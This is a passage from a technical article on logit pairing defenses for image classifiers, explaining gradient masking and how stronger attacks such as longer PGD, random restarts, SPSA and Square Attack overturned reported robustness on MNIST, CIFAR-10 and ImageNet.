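# Logit pairing defenses and gradient masking

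## Adversarial examples, gradient masking and the three logit pairing methods

Logit pairing is a family of training methods meant to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow at Google Brain proposed three such methods in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and reported high robustness for all of them. Within eight months, two other groups showed that much of this robustness was an artifact of the tests, because the attacks had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

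*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports that a model that Google had trained with adversarial logit pairing and released classified 0.6% of images correctly under a targeted attack. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), stronger attacks reduced accuracy to 5% or less for the two methods that need less computation, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. Adversarial logit pairing combined with adversarial training held up better, but its advantage over adversarial training alone was much smaller than first reported, and absent in some tests.

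### How an attack works

A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$ and then converts the scores into probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, here the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the same loss.

The changes to an image must be limited, because an attacker who could change it freely could replace a cat with a dog. The usual limit is epsilon (ε), the most that any single pixel may change. On the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, ε = 16 lets each pixel become up to 16 levels brighter or darker. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers usually allow ε = 76.5, or 30% of the range.

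A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, a definition that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses. A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, some of them nearly alike, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore preferred targeted attacks as the test of an attacker's skill. They added that a defense that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks, because resisting every wrong class is harder than resisting one.

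The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. It starts from a random point within ε of the image $x$ and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for weights $\theta$ and true class $y$, and the sign of its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to $\epsilon$. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, and the attack starts it at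 103, a gradient that stays positive moves it to 105, 107 and then 108, where the projection holds it. A targeted attack instead changes the pixels to lower the loss for the chosen wrong class.

The attacker chooses the step size, the number of steps, and the number of random restarts, which are further runs from new starting points. The attack succeeds on an image if the model misclassifies the result of any run. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 2.55.

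### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose an attack on a classifier finds adversarial examples for 70 of 100 test images. For each of the other 30, either no adversarial example exists within ε of the image or the attack missed it. Adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a given attack, is therefore an upper bound on its true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it.

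Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) put this into symbols in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss at the worst allowed version of each image, and $\hat{R}(\theta, f)$ the average loss at the versions that some attack $f$ finds. Then $\hat{R} \le R$, and they call the gap $R - \hat{R}$ the model's obscurity to that attack. A high score can come from a small $R$ or from a large gap, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

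A proof establishes that no change within ε alters the predicted class of a particular image, whatever attack is invented later. Images without a proof may also be safe, so the proven share is a lower bound on the share that are safe. Mosbach and colleagues noted in 2018 that such bounds were usually too small to be useful unless the model was trained to raise them, and that the methods did not scale to ImageNet. Defenses at that scale could therefore be evaluated only with attacks.

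A stronger attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy even for a model that held up well. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, but 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

### Gradient masking

PGD relies on a model's gradients to find adversarial examples, so it works poorly when those gradients are misleading. *Gradient masking* occurs when a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients are poor guides to them. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also described a way around it. The attacker trains a substitute model with usable gradients, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the original.

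Gradient masking can make a classifier look robust when it is as vulnerable as before. Goodfellow (2018) gives a toy example in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, written a month after the logit pairing paper he co-authored. He puts a staircase function, $h(x) = \lceil cx \rceil / c$, in front of an undefended classifier, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $c = 255$. Pixel values in ordinary digital images already match the levels of the staircase, so the function leaves these images unchanged, and every adversarial example among them still works. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero there and PGD cannot use it to find adversarial examples.

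Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) found that a network can learn to mask its gradients when training uses only one-step attacks. They compared the changes that a one-step and a multi-step attack proposed for the same images. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.13 on a standard ImageNet network and 0.02 on one trained with one-step attacks. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), but they no longer pointed in a useful direction. Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three inventors of logit pairing, had therefore already seen this failure.

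By early 2018, gradient masking seemed to be the norm among defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, their term for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some randomized the input or the network at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. That February, Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points instead of using the model's own gradients. SPSA reduced one ImageNet defense's accuracy at ε = 2 from 75% to 0%.

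Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of gradient masking. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, an attacker without access to the weights may do better than one with it, random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a larger ε may not help the attacker. An attack with no limit on ε may also fail, when it should succeed every time. They acknowledged that these checks can miss cases, and logit pairing was hard to assess with them. It adds no randomness at test time and no non-differentiable operations, so any masking would have to come from training, as it did in the work of Tramèr and colleagues.

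Gradient masking is still a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defense looks effective and then breaks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) runs SPSA alongside PGD to check for it and finds it in one of the model types tested.

### Adversarial training and its cost

One of the two ICLR defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8. It poses training as a contest:

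$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximization. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images.

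This training is slow because each step of the attack needs a full pass of gradients back through the network. If normal training takes time $N$, training against a $k$-step attack takes roughly $kN$. Nobody had yet made PGD training work on ImageNet when Kannan and colleagues tried it. They used 53 machines, including three backups, with one graphics processor each, for about six days. They also departed from the formula by training on both clean and adversarial images, which improved accuracy on clean ones. They used this mixed training as the baseline for evaluating logit pairing.

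### The three penalties

All three methods add a term, weighted by $\lambda$, to the training loss. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of logits and $m$ the number of images in a batch. Kannan and colleagues used what they call an $L^2$ loss between logits. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) writes this loss as a squared distance for the adversarial version.

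*Adversarial logit pairing* (ALP) compares each image $x^{(i)}$ with its own adversarial version $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\right\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the loss of adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that adversarial training tells a network to call both the cat and the altered cat "cat", but gives it no sign that the altered cat resembles this particular cat more than any other. The penalty supplies that sign. They hoped it would steer the network toward features that matter, such as the position of the ears, and away from whatever the attack had exploited.

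*Clean logit pairing* (CLP) needs no adversarial examples. It pairs unaltered images at random, so that the two usually belong to different classes:

$$J_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left\|f(x^{(i)}) - f(x^{(i+m/2)})\right\|_2^2$$

This method had no theory behind it. It began as a control to measure how much of ALP's effect came from the pairing loss itself, and its inventors proposed it as a separate method after its high scores surprised them.

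*Logit squeezing* (LSQ) followed from a guess about why the control had worked. Perhaps CLP simply made the logits smaller and so kept the network from becoming overconfident. To test that, Kannan and colleagues penalized the size of the logits directly. They described the penalty only in words, as one on the norm of the logits; with a squared norm it reads

$$J_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|f(x^{(i)})\right\|_2^2$$

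A made-up batch of two images and three classes shows what each penalty measures.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Ship logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat, altered | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Ship | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ship, altered | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The attack has worked on the cat, whose altered version scores highest as a dog, and failed on the ship. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalties are:

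- ALP: (6−3)² + (2−5)² + (1−1)² = 18 for the cat and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for the ship, an average of 10.
- CLP: (6−1)² + (2−0)² + (1−5)² = 45 for the one pair of clean images.
- LSQ: 36 + 4 + 1 = 41 for the cat and 1 + 0 + 25 = 26 for the ship, an average of 33.5.

Halving every logit in the table cuts each penalty to a quarter, to 2.5, 11.25 and about 8.4, but changes no predictions. The network still classifies the altered cat as a dog. A network can therefore reduce these penalties considerably without removing its adversarial examples. The cross-entropy loss discourages this somewhat, since halving the logits lowers the probability of "cat" for the clean image from 98% to 82%. When ALP is added to adversarial training, the cross-entropy also penalizes the wrong label on the altered cat. CLP and LSQ lack this second penalty because their training never includes the altered cat.

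CLP and LSQ added Gaussian noise to the images during training but not at test time. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly 0 to about 25%. Both methods were attractive because they required little extra computation. The amount depends on the number of logits, not on the size of the network or the number of attack steps, and Kannan and colleagues hoped the methods would lead to defenses that were "essentially free".

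### The results reported in March 2018

The table gives the adversarial accuracies that Kannan and colleagues reported under white-box PGD and, for ImageNet, under the worst of several white-box attacks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. A dash means they tabulated no result for that combination.

| Dataset and attack | Adversarial training | ALP | CLP | LSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
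| MNIST, ε = 76.5, 40 steps of 2.55 | 93.2% | 96.4% | – | 86.4% |
| SVHN, ε = 12, 10 steps of 3 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% | – |
| ImageNet, ε up to 16, at most 10 steps of up to 2, targeted | 3.9% | 27.9% | – | – |

ALP's most prominent result was on ImageNet, where it reached 27.9% accuracy. Under the same attacks, the best earlier model, adversarially trained by Kurakin and others, reached 1.5%, and the Google team's own adversarial training reached 3.9%. A second network architecture trained with ALP reached 30.2%, compared with 1.6% for label smoothing and 0.1% for mixup, two other regularization methods.

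The attack behind those figures was short, however. Ten steps of size 2 can move a pixel by at most 20 levels, while the allowed range at ε = 16 is 32 levels wide, so a pixel whose random start was near one end could not reach the other. This might matter a great deal on a rugged loss surface (the loss as a function of the input image), though it would hardly matter on a smooth one, where many routes lead uphill.

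On MNIST, ALP beat adversarial training by 3.2 points under one setting of the attack. This is weak evidence that ALP is more robust, because Mądry and colleagues had seen their own MNIST model lose 3.9 points when the attack used more steps and restarts. LSQ came within 7 points of adversarial training on MNIST, and CLP came within about 5 on SVHN, even though neither method trained on adversarial examples.

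Kannan and colleagues wrote that they had no proof that their models' true robustness was close to what they had measured. They also wrote that the defenses were not yet sufficient to protect a real system, and that others might develop attacks against them.

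## The adversarial logit pairing models that Google released

In July 2018, Google published its code for adversarial logit pairing and some trained networks, so outsiders could attack the defense directly. One network classified ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. Google had fine-tuned another on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes and images of the same size. Both were ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer architecture. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the ImageNet network that month, and Mosbach and colleagues attacked the Tiny ImageNet one in October.

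### The attack on the ImageNet model

Engstrom and colleagues first used the evaluation code included in the release, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When they raised this to 100 steps, the model's accuracy fell sharply. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if the attack converged.

At ε = 16, with a wrong class drawn at random as the target for each image, the attack made the model predict the target class on 98.6% of images. The model still classified 0.6% correctly. On the remaining 0.8%, it predicted some other wrong class, which counts as a failure for both the attacker and the model.

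The untargeted attack left 0.1% of images correct, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Kannan and colleagues had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks on ImageNet, so the 0.6% under targeted attack is the fairer test of their claim. An undefended network also fell to roughly 0% under the same attacks. At this ε, training with ALP made the attack take longer but did not stop it from succeeding.

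### Why a short attack failed

To see what slowed the attack, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss surface around individual test images. They moved an image $\hat{x}$ in two directions at once and recorded the loss at each point:

$$g(a, b) = L(\hat{x} + a\,r_1 + b\,r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ is the sign of the gradient at $\hat{x}$, the direction PGD would take from there, and $r_2$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s. Compared with the undefended network, the ALP network sometimes had a lower loss close to the image and a bumpier loss surface around it. Either feature would hamper an attack with few steps. If the loss is low near the image, the attacker has to move further before the loss rises much. On a bumpy surface, the gradient predicts how the loss changes only over a short distance, so PGD uses many of its steps to change direction.

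These plots are suggestive at best, because an attacker can change 12,288 values in a 64-by-64-pixel color image and each plot covers only a two-dimensional slice of that space. The word "sometimes" also comes from Engstrom and colleagues.

For a single image, they also plotted the loss after each step of PGD on both networks and marked the step at which the attack succeeded. PGD took more steps to fool the ALP network, under both targeted and untargeted attacks, but it eventually succeeded. They report that this was generally true of all the images they tested.

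This is a mild case of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques to get past many of the ICLR defenses, but ordinary PGD could still find adversarial examples for this network by following its gradients for more steps.

Slowing an attack down may not help a defender much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that there are few realistic situations where an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check that the attack does not succeed more often. That check would probably have shown that the default of 20 steps here was too few.

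### Two objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ALP departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues by training partly on clean images, rather than only on altered ones, and by using targeted adversarial examples.

Engstrom and colleagues write the ALP objective like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda D\big(f(x), f(x+\delta^*)\big)\right]$$

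where $\delta^*$ is the change that the attack finds and $D$ is a distance between logits. The classification loss $L$ covers the clean image alone. This is not quite the formula that Kannan and colleagues gave, in which the pairing penalty comes on top of the full loss of adversarial training, altered images included.

For the altered cat in the made-up batch above, the missing term is a cross-entropy loss of about 2.14, because the network gives "cat" a probability of only 12%. Without that term, only the pairing penalty discourages the mistake. Training can reduce that penalty by shrinking the logits, but also by distorting the loss surface so that the short attack used in training finds only weak changes. The resulting surface would look much like the one in the plots.

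The second objection is that Kannan and colleagues trained on adversarial examples from targeted attacks, which do not directly maximize the loss in the min-max problem. They cited advice about ImageNet from Athalye and colleagues, but Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice was about evaluating attacks and did not extend to training or to showing that a defense is secure.

Engstrom and colleagues trained no networks to test either objection, but Mosbach and colleagues later trained some that help test them. The table gives the accuracy of four of their Tiny ImageNet networks, all trained adversarially without logit pairing, under targeted PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts.

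| Training images | Untargeted examples in training | Targeted examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half adversarial | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| All adversarial | 12.5% | 16.3% |

Including clean images in training lowered robustness when the adversarial examples were targeted and raised it when they were untargeted. Untargeted examples improved robustness in the half-clean networks, which Mosbach and colleagues took as support for the second objection, but not in the all-adversarial networks. The network with 12.5% could not have scored much higher, since it classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly. All four networks scored well above the 0.6% of Google's ImageNet model, so neither clean images in training nor targeted examples can explain a collapse that large.

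Google's model failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks, which is a simpler reason to doubt that targeted training was the main fault. Targeted training might explain why a model resists targeted attacks but fails against untargeted ones. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also trained on targeted examples, with no clean images in the batches. Their plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy on full ImageNet under a targeted attack of 2,000 steps at ε = 16.

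The more likely fault is that the models were trained without a classification loss on adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own ALP networks on Tiny ImageNet without that loss, and accuracy under attack was below 2% whether or not the adversarial examples used in training were targeted.

### The Tiny ImageNet model

Mosbach and colleagues also attacked the second network from Google's release, the one fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Their code repository, *evaluating logit pairing methods* (2018), lists it beside the networks they trained. The network classified 72.0% of clean images correctly. They tested it on 1,000 images at ε = 16, with the target class either chosen at random or set to the one the network rated least probable for the image.

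| PGD attack | Accuracy, random target | Accuracy, least likely target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 2, one run | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| 400 steps of 4, one run | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts | 3.6% | 4.2% |

With random targets, the longer attack with larger steps caused most of the fall, reducing the number of correctly classified images from about 318 in 1,000 to about 100. Restarts then removed roughly 64 more. Their evaluation code draws one random target per image, keeps it for every run, and counts an image as correct only if the network gets it right after all of them. The restarts therefore targeted the same wrong class each time, and for those roughly 64 images the outcome depended on where the attack began.

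This attack took up to 40,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 10 for the short one. An undefended network that Mosbach and colleagues trained on the same data ended at 0.4%, so the 3.6% may reflect a little real robustness. It may equally reflect a few adversarial examples that even this attack missed.

The fine-tuned model did give steadier predictions on images that change gradually through noise, blur, weather effects and similar distortions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) tested a publicly available ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with ALP. The model scored 41% and 40% lower than the comparison network on two measures of prediction instability. No attacker chooses these changes to cause an error, so a network can become much steadier under them and still have an adversarial example near almost every image.

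### The unreleased models

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result on the ImageNet model, but told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the figures in their own paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from different networks, although Engstrom and colleagues' table puts them side by side, with a footnote explaining the difference. Engstrom and colleagues don't report the released network's accuracy under the default 20 steps, so how far its accuracy fell is unknown.

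The released models differed from those in the original paper in ways that could matter. Kannan and colleagues got their 27.9% with InceptionV3 and their 30.2% with ResNet-101, while the released model was a ResNet-50. The difference in training loss is more serious. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked had learned to classify from clean examples only, while the original paper mainly recommended adding ALP to adversarial training with half clean and half adversarial images. The Tiny ImageNet model had the same limitation, so neither attack tested the version of the method that the paper mainly recommended.

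The two attacks do refute the idea that the pairing penalty can make an ImageNet-scale network robust without a classification loss on adversarial examples. They also remove most of the reason to believe the 27.9% figure. Kannan and colleagues' attacks on ImageNet stopped at 10 steps. After 10 steps, the released Tiny ImageNet model scored 31.8%, much like the unreleased models, before falling to 3.6%. The comparison is loose because Tiny ImageNet has a fifth as many classes, but it shows that a model can score about 30% under such an attack and have almost no robustness. The unreleased models may have been more robust, since adversarial training does help, but the published tests cannot establish how much more.

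Engstrom and colleagues' table also mistakenly lists 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. That figure belongs to Kurakin and others' earlier network, and Kannan and colleagues reported 3.9% for the Mądry method. The mistake makes ALP's claimed gain over adversarial training look like 26.4 points instead of 24, but it does not affect the attack.

The 3.9% baseline understated what adversarial training could do on ImageNet. In December 2018, Xie and colleagues reported 52.5% accuracy for their ResNet-152 under a 10-step attack at ε = 16, without logit pairing. They trained it on 128 graphics processors against a 30-step attack. They warned that their comparison with ALP was between whole systems, because the architectures and implementations also differed. Even so, much of ALP's apparent advantage on ImageNet may have come from a weak baseline. Xie and colleagues used ALP's 27.9% as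 the previous best result, but called the method's claimed robustness "subject to controversy".

Two of ALP's three inventors, Goodfellow and Kurakin, came close to a public response in February 2019, when they co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with Carlini and others. Carlini and colleagues wrote that most proposed defenses are soon shown to have had incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and they cited Engstrom and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues among the evidence. They also advised researchers to release the same model they evaluated in their paper, because a different one is "significantly less useful" for checking the results. They gave no new figure for the unreleased ALP models.

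## Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing under stronger attacks

Google didn't release any networks trained with CLP or LSQ, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own for their October 2018 study. Like Kannan and colleagues, they added Gaussian noise to the training images and used LeNet, a small network, for MNIST. They used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for Tiny ImageNet.

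### Three attacks on each network

They attacked each network on 1,000 randomly drawn test images, at ε = 76.5 for MNIST and ε = 16 for the other two datasets. They began with PGD's default settings, 40 steps of size 2.55 on MNIST and 10 steps of size 2 on the others. They then ran a grid search over step sizes and step counts and chose 200 steps of size 50 on MNIST and 400 steps of size 4 on the others. They repeated the tuned attack from 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on the others. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet targeted a random wrong class, and the rest were untargeted.

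| Dataset | Training | No attack | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one run | Tuned PGD, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | LSQ | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSQ | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
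| Tiny ImageNet | Undefended | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSQ | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On MNIST, the stronger attacks reduced the adversarial accuracy of CLP and LSQ to 5% or less, while the ALP networks in the same study stayed above 85%. Attack tuning alone lowered the accuracy of both CLP and LSQ by more than 30 percentage points. The default attack can move a pixel by at most 102 levels, although the allowed range is 153 levels wide. With a step size of 50, the attack can cross most of that range in three steps.

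CLP on CIFAR-10 differs in that it had little apparent robustness to lose, scoring 2.8% under the default attack. Its accuracy on clean images was also 9 points below the undefended network's. On Tiny ImageNet, the final scores of CLP and LSQ were higher than the undefended network's by three or four images in 1,000. When the attack targeted the least likely class instead of a random one, all three networks scored 0.0%.

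The drawback of retraining is that these are not the networks Kannan and colleagues tested. The new LSQ network scored 70.6% on MNIST under default PGD, compared with the 86.4% that Kannan and colleagues reported. Mosbach and colleagues also left out SVHN, where CLP had scored 39.1%. The original networks may have been somewhat harder to attack, but a 16-point difference under a weak attack is unlikely to mean real robustness under a strong one.

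### Small logits and rugged loss surfaces

Small logits alone cannot protect a network, although Kannan and colleagues had guessed that CLP worked by making the logits smaller. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor changes no predictions, as the made-up batch showed, so every adversarial example still works.

Rescaling does not stop PGD from finding those examples either. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient that PGD follows when it raises the cross-entropy loss. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it simplifies to

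$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class. Smaller logits change the length of this gradient, but PGD uses only its sign. They also change the weight on each wrong class. For the clean cat in the made-up batch, with logits of 6, 2 and 1, "dog" has about 2.7 times the weight of "ship", and halving the logits reduces that to about 1.6. The direction may shift a little, but the attack still pushes the score for "cat" down relative to the others.

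Large logits are more likely than small ones to obstruct PGD. When $p_y$ is almost 1, every term in the formula is almost 0, and a computer may round the gradient to exactly 0. Its sign is then also 0, so the pixels don't change. Croce and Hein showed this on another group's CIFAR-10 defense, where PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found zero gradients in convolutional networks that they had trained, without any defense, to tell filled ballot bubbles from blank ones. Logit squeezing alone would tend to make such a network easier to attack.

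Local maxima in the loss surface, however, do stop PGD. At a local maximum, every small change to the image lowers the loss, even if an adversarial example with a much higher loss lies elsewhere within ε. An attack with small steps climbs to the nearest maximum and then moves back and forth around it. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions around the first eight test images. They found many local maxima for CLP on MNIST, but for LSQ on CIFAR-10 they found them around only some of the images.

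These plots, like those of Google's ALP model, show only thin slices of the loss surface, so the attack results are better evidence. Larger steps can jump over a small peak, and a new starting point may lie on the slope of a higher one. Both changes helped the attacker greatly on MNIST, as expected if local maxima were the obstacle.

It is less clear why the two methods produce such a surface. The noise seems to matter as much as the penalty. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) trained MNIST networks with noise alone, logit squeezing alone, and both, then attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack was about 11% with noise alone, 0% with squeezing alone, and 79% with both. The network trained with squeezing alone also did poorly on clean images, at 64%. They suggest that noise extends the penalty's effect from the training images to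 the region around them, which is also where PGD starts.

### How many restarts are enough

To see how much the final loss depends on the starting point, Mosbach and colleagues took individual MNIST images and ran PGD on the CLP network from 10,000 random starts each. They plotted the final losses for each image in a histogram. For some images, only a small share of the runs reached a high loss.

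Each histogram has a line at a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. Above this line, the network gives the right class a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes share more than 0.9, so at least one of them must score higher than the right class. The network can also make a mistake well below the line. If the right class has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.5, the loss is only 0.92. Counting the runs above the line therefore gives a minimum number of successful attacks.

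Suppose a run from a random start fools the network with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a single run succeeds with probability $q$ = 0.001, the usual evaluation with one start will almost certainly count the image as robust. The attack succeeds about 9.5% of the time with 100 starts, about 63% with 1,000, and more than 99.99% with 10,000. An image with $q$ = 0.00001 would still survive 10,000 starts about 90% of the time. Some of the 41 MNIST images that the CLP network still classified correctly may have a similarly small $q$.

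An attack this thorough takes 2 million gradient steps for one small image (10,000 runs of 200 steps), compared with 40 for the default attack. Few researchers would routinely test a new defense this way, and nobody could do it at the scale of ImageNet.

### Attacks that do not use the model's gradients

If a model's gradients are misleading, an attack can avoid using them. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, an attack from Uesato and colleagues that estimates a gradient from the loss at pairs of nearby points. They ran it once per image, with 200 steps on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

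Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, later attacked the same CLP and LSQ networks by random search. Two of them, Andriushchenko and Hein, had also worked on the 2018 study. Their attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by ε in a random direction. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and moves its pixels to one end of their allowed range, keeping the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. The squares shrink during the search. They allowed 20,000 queries per image and a single run, and compared the result with Bandits and SignHunter, two earlier attacks that also use only the model's outputs.

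| Network | SPSA | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 44.8% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| LSQ, MNIST | 54.1% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| LSQ, CIFAR-10 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

SPSA was a stronger attack than default PGD on all four networks, which is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. The evidence is not clear-cut, because SPSA also beat default PGD by 2 to 7 points on networks trained adversarially without ALP. The margin on CLP and LSQ was 13 to 18 points, except for CLP on CIFAR-10, where default PGD had already left almost no accuracy to remove.

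Even so, the models classified about half of the MNIST images correctly under SPSA, and anyone relying on that attack would have concluded that the two methods worked. Estimating the gradient helps when the true gradient is zero or meaningless, as with Goodfellow's staircase. But SPSA still increases the loss step by step, so it can get stuck at a local maximum just as PGD can. Andriushchenko and colleagues make the same point about black-box attacks that estimate gradients from finite differences.

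Square Attack makes large changes to whole blocks of pixels and doesn't use gradients. On MNIST, it nearly matched PGD with 10,000 restarts against CLP and beat it against LSQ, with about a hundredth as many evaluations of the network. The 5.0% accuracy that PGD left for LSQ was therefore still an overestimate of its robustness. But neither attack was stronger on every network. Square Attack can also get stuck, because it accepts only changes that help immediately. On CIFAR-10, it left LSQ with 7.2% accuracy, about the same as one run of tuned PGD and four times as high as PGD with 100 restarts.

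In 2020, Croce and Hein packaged such a mix as AutoAttack, which combines Square Attack with two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and another white-box attack. It became the usual test for new defenses, but gradient masking can still cause it to overestimate robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a randomized set of networks that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

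### Heavier noise, and a case for logit squeezing

Shafahi and colleagues came to a much more favorable view of logit squeezing. They approximated the change needed to turn the right class $y$ into a wrong class $\bar{y}$ by treating the logits as straight lines around the image:

$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_{\bar{y}}}{\left\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_{\bar{y}}\right\|_1}$$

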